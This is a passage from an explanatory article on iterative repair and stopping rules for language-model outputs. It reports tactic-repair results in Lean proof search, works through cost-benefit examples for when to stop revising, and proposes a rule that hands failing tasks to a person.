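In *Fix, Not Just Resample*, Deng and colleagues studied the same choice inside a search for formal proofs. The search builds a proof one tactic at a time, and a small model proposes several candidates at each step. When Lean rejects one, APRIL's repair model receives the tactic, the goal and the error message, and suggests a replacement. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of 1,990 theorems proved and the average running time, with a limit of 600 seconds per theorem.

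| Candidates per step | No repair | One repair | Two repairs | Three repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% (30 s) | 9.0% (30 s) | 9.4% (32 s) | 9.4% (33 s) |
| 3 | 20.9% (55 s) | 23.8% (84 s) | 24.3% (98 s) | 24.3% (97 s) |
| 5 | 29.9% (116 s) | 33.5% (192 s) | 33.9% (222 s) | 34.0% (237 s) |
| 8 | 34.8% (201 s) | 38.7% (367 s) | 38.8% (450 s) | 38.8% (486 s) |

Repair helped in every row, and the first repair attempt produced 84% to 96% of the gain from three attempts. With five candidates, allowing one repair per failed tactic added 71 theorems, and allowing two more repairs added only 11.

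Repair looks less favourable when the settings in the table are compared by running time. Five candidates with one repair solved 33.5% of the theorems in 192 seconds, while eight candidates without repair solved 34.8% in 201. Three candidates with one repair solved 23.8% in 84 seconds, and linear interpolation between the no-repair results for three and five candidates gives about 25% at that time. Repair had a clear advantage only with a single candidate, where it solved 38 more theorems and added only 0.6 seconds to the average time per theorem attempted. Among the slower settings, eight candidates with one repair had the best score for its running time, but no run without repair took that long.

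Deng and colleagues warn that average times are misleading because theorems that reach the time limit inflate them. They prefer to count the theorems solved within a given time. With eight candidates, one repair added 0.6 points at 100 seconds and 2.8 points at 600. Their count is a better measure than average time, but it still compares searches with the same number of candidates. A search with few candidates can run out of tactics to try, and then extra time doesn't help. A builder needs to know whether a search with repair solves more theorems than one without repair that uses the best number of candidates for the same time limit.

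The repair model was also much larger than the one proposing tactics. Nobody had it propose tactics without an error message, so its size may account for some of the gain.

A weaker search, with five candidates and no tool for finding relevant theorems, showed the same pattern on a set of competition problems. On 98 problems, one repair raised the share solved from 21.4% to 39.8%, and a second raised it to 42.9%. On another 89, the share rose from 19.1% to 30.3% and then to 31.5%.

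A single repair attempt failed on most rejected tactics. With eight candidates, it fixed 14.6% of tactics that had made no progress, but only 1.8% of type mismatches and 0.8% of unsolved goals and timeouts. It fixed only 2.0% of "failed to synthesize" errors, the type that Li and colleagues' prover fixed most often. Which errors are most worth repairing therefore depends on the model, and a builder can find out by logging which repairs work.

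### When to stop

Most loops stop after a fixed number of rounds. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) instead compares the improvement expected from another round with the resources it would use. To make this comparison, a builder needs to know how quickly the improvement shrinks from round to round.

The gains from further revisions usually shrink quickly. CRITIC got most of its gain in two or three rounds, and Arimbur's models got 76% to 95% of theirs from two repairs. However, on the exact-length tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 41% after four revisions to 70% after eight, so a limit of three revisions would have been too low. Continuing well past eight rarely helped. Of 144 selected runs that had failed after eight revisions, 12 succeeded by the 32nd, and ten of those were from Llama 3.1 8B.

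Further attempts are less likely to succeed partly because each failure is evidence that the task is hard. Suppose that half of a loop's tasks are easy, with a 60% chance that any fresh draft is right, and half are hard, with a 2% chance. The first draft has a 31% chance of success. With an exact checker, the chance falls to 19% after one failure, 10% after two, 6% after three and 4% after four. If a correct answer saves $10 of somebody's time and an attempt costs 50 cents, another attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 5%, so the loop should make four attempts and then hand the task to a person.

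An unreliable checker is a reason to stop sooner, because each attempt is another chance for a wrong draft to pass. The checker in the earlier example flags 70% of wrong drafts and 10% of right ones. After one flagged draft, the next has about a 21% chance of being right. That gives a 19% chance that the second draft is right and passes, and a 24% chance that it is wrong and passes. If accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, a second attempt does more harm than good on average, even if it takes no extra time or compute.

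The pass rate can rise even when the drafts aren't improving. If a checker wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect drafts and its mistakes are independent, a model that can't do the task at all still has a 76% chance of getting at least one draft accepted in four attempts. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) therefore recommends modelling the checker's errors separately from the true quality of the drafts.

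A model that repeats its output needs a different response from one that is improving slowly. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) measures how much the meaning of a text changes between drafts and stops revising when the change is small. That suits an essay, but a correction may consist only of changing "45 minutes" to "2 hours", which hardly alters a paragraph. For code, proofs and facts, checking for identical drafts and unchanged errors is safer. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) found that successive attempts to debug code lose effectiveness roughly exponentially, and it restarts from the original task at a point calculated for each model.

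These results suggest the following rule for a loop with a reliable checker:

1. Save every draft and its result, and stop when one passes.
2. After a failure, repair the draft once, giving the model the located error. Allow a second repair only if the error has changed.
3. If a draft or an error comes back, start again from the original task without the failed drafts.
4. Before each attempt, compare its expected benefit with its cost, using success rates from a labelled sample.
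5. Hand over to a person when the cost is higher, or when a fresh draft fails in the same way as an old one.

Suppose the median function returns 3 for [4, 1, 3, 2], where the test expects 2.5. The first repair averages two values for every list, so this test passes but the test for lists of odd length fails. The error is new, so the loop allows a second repair. The model goes back to its original function, so the loop starts again without the history. If the new program also returns 3, the loop has used its four attempts and hands the task over.

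More samples would probably not have helped at that point. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that sampling can reduce random errors but not systematic errors that the samples share. The person should receive the request, the best draft, the failing test and the fact that two separate attempts gave the same result. The model may have misunderstood the request, but the test could also be wrong. Some programs use the upper of the two middle values as the median, and only the person who asked for the function knows which one they wanted.
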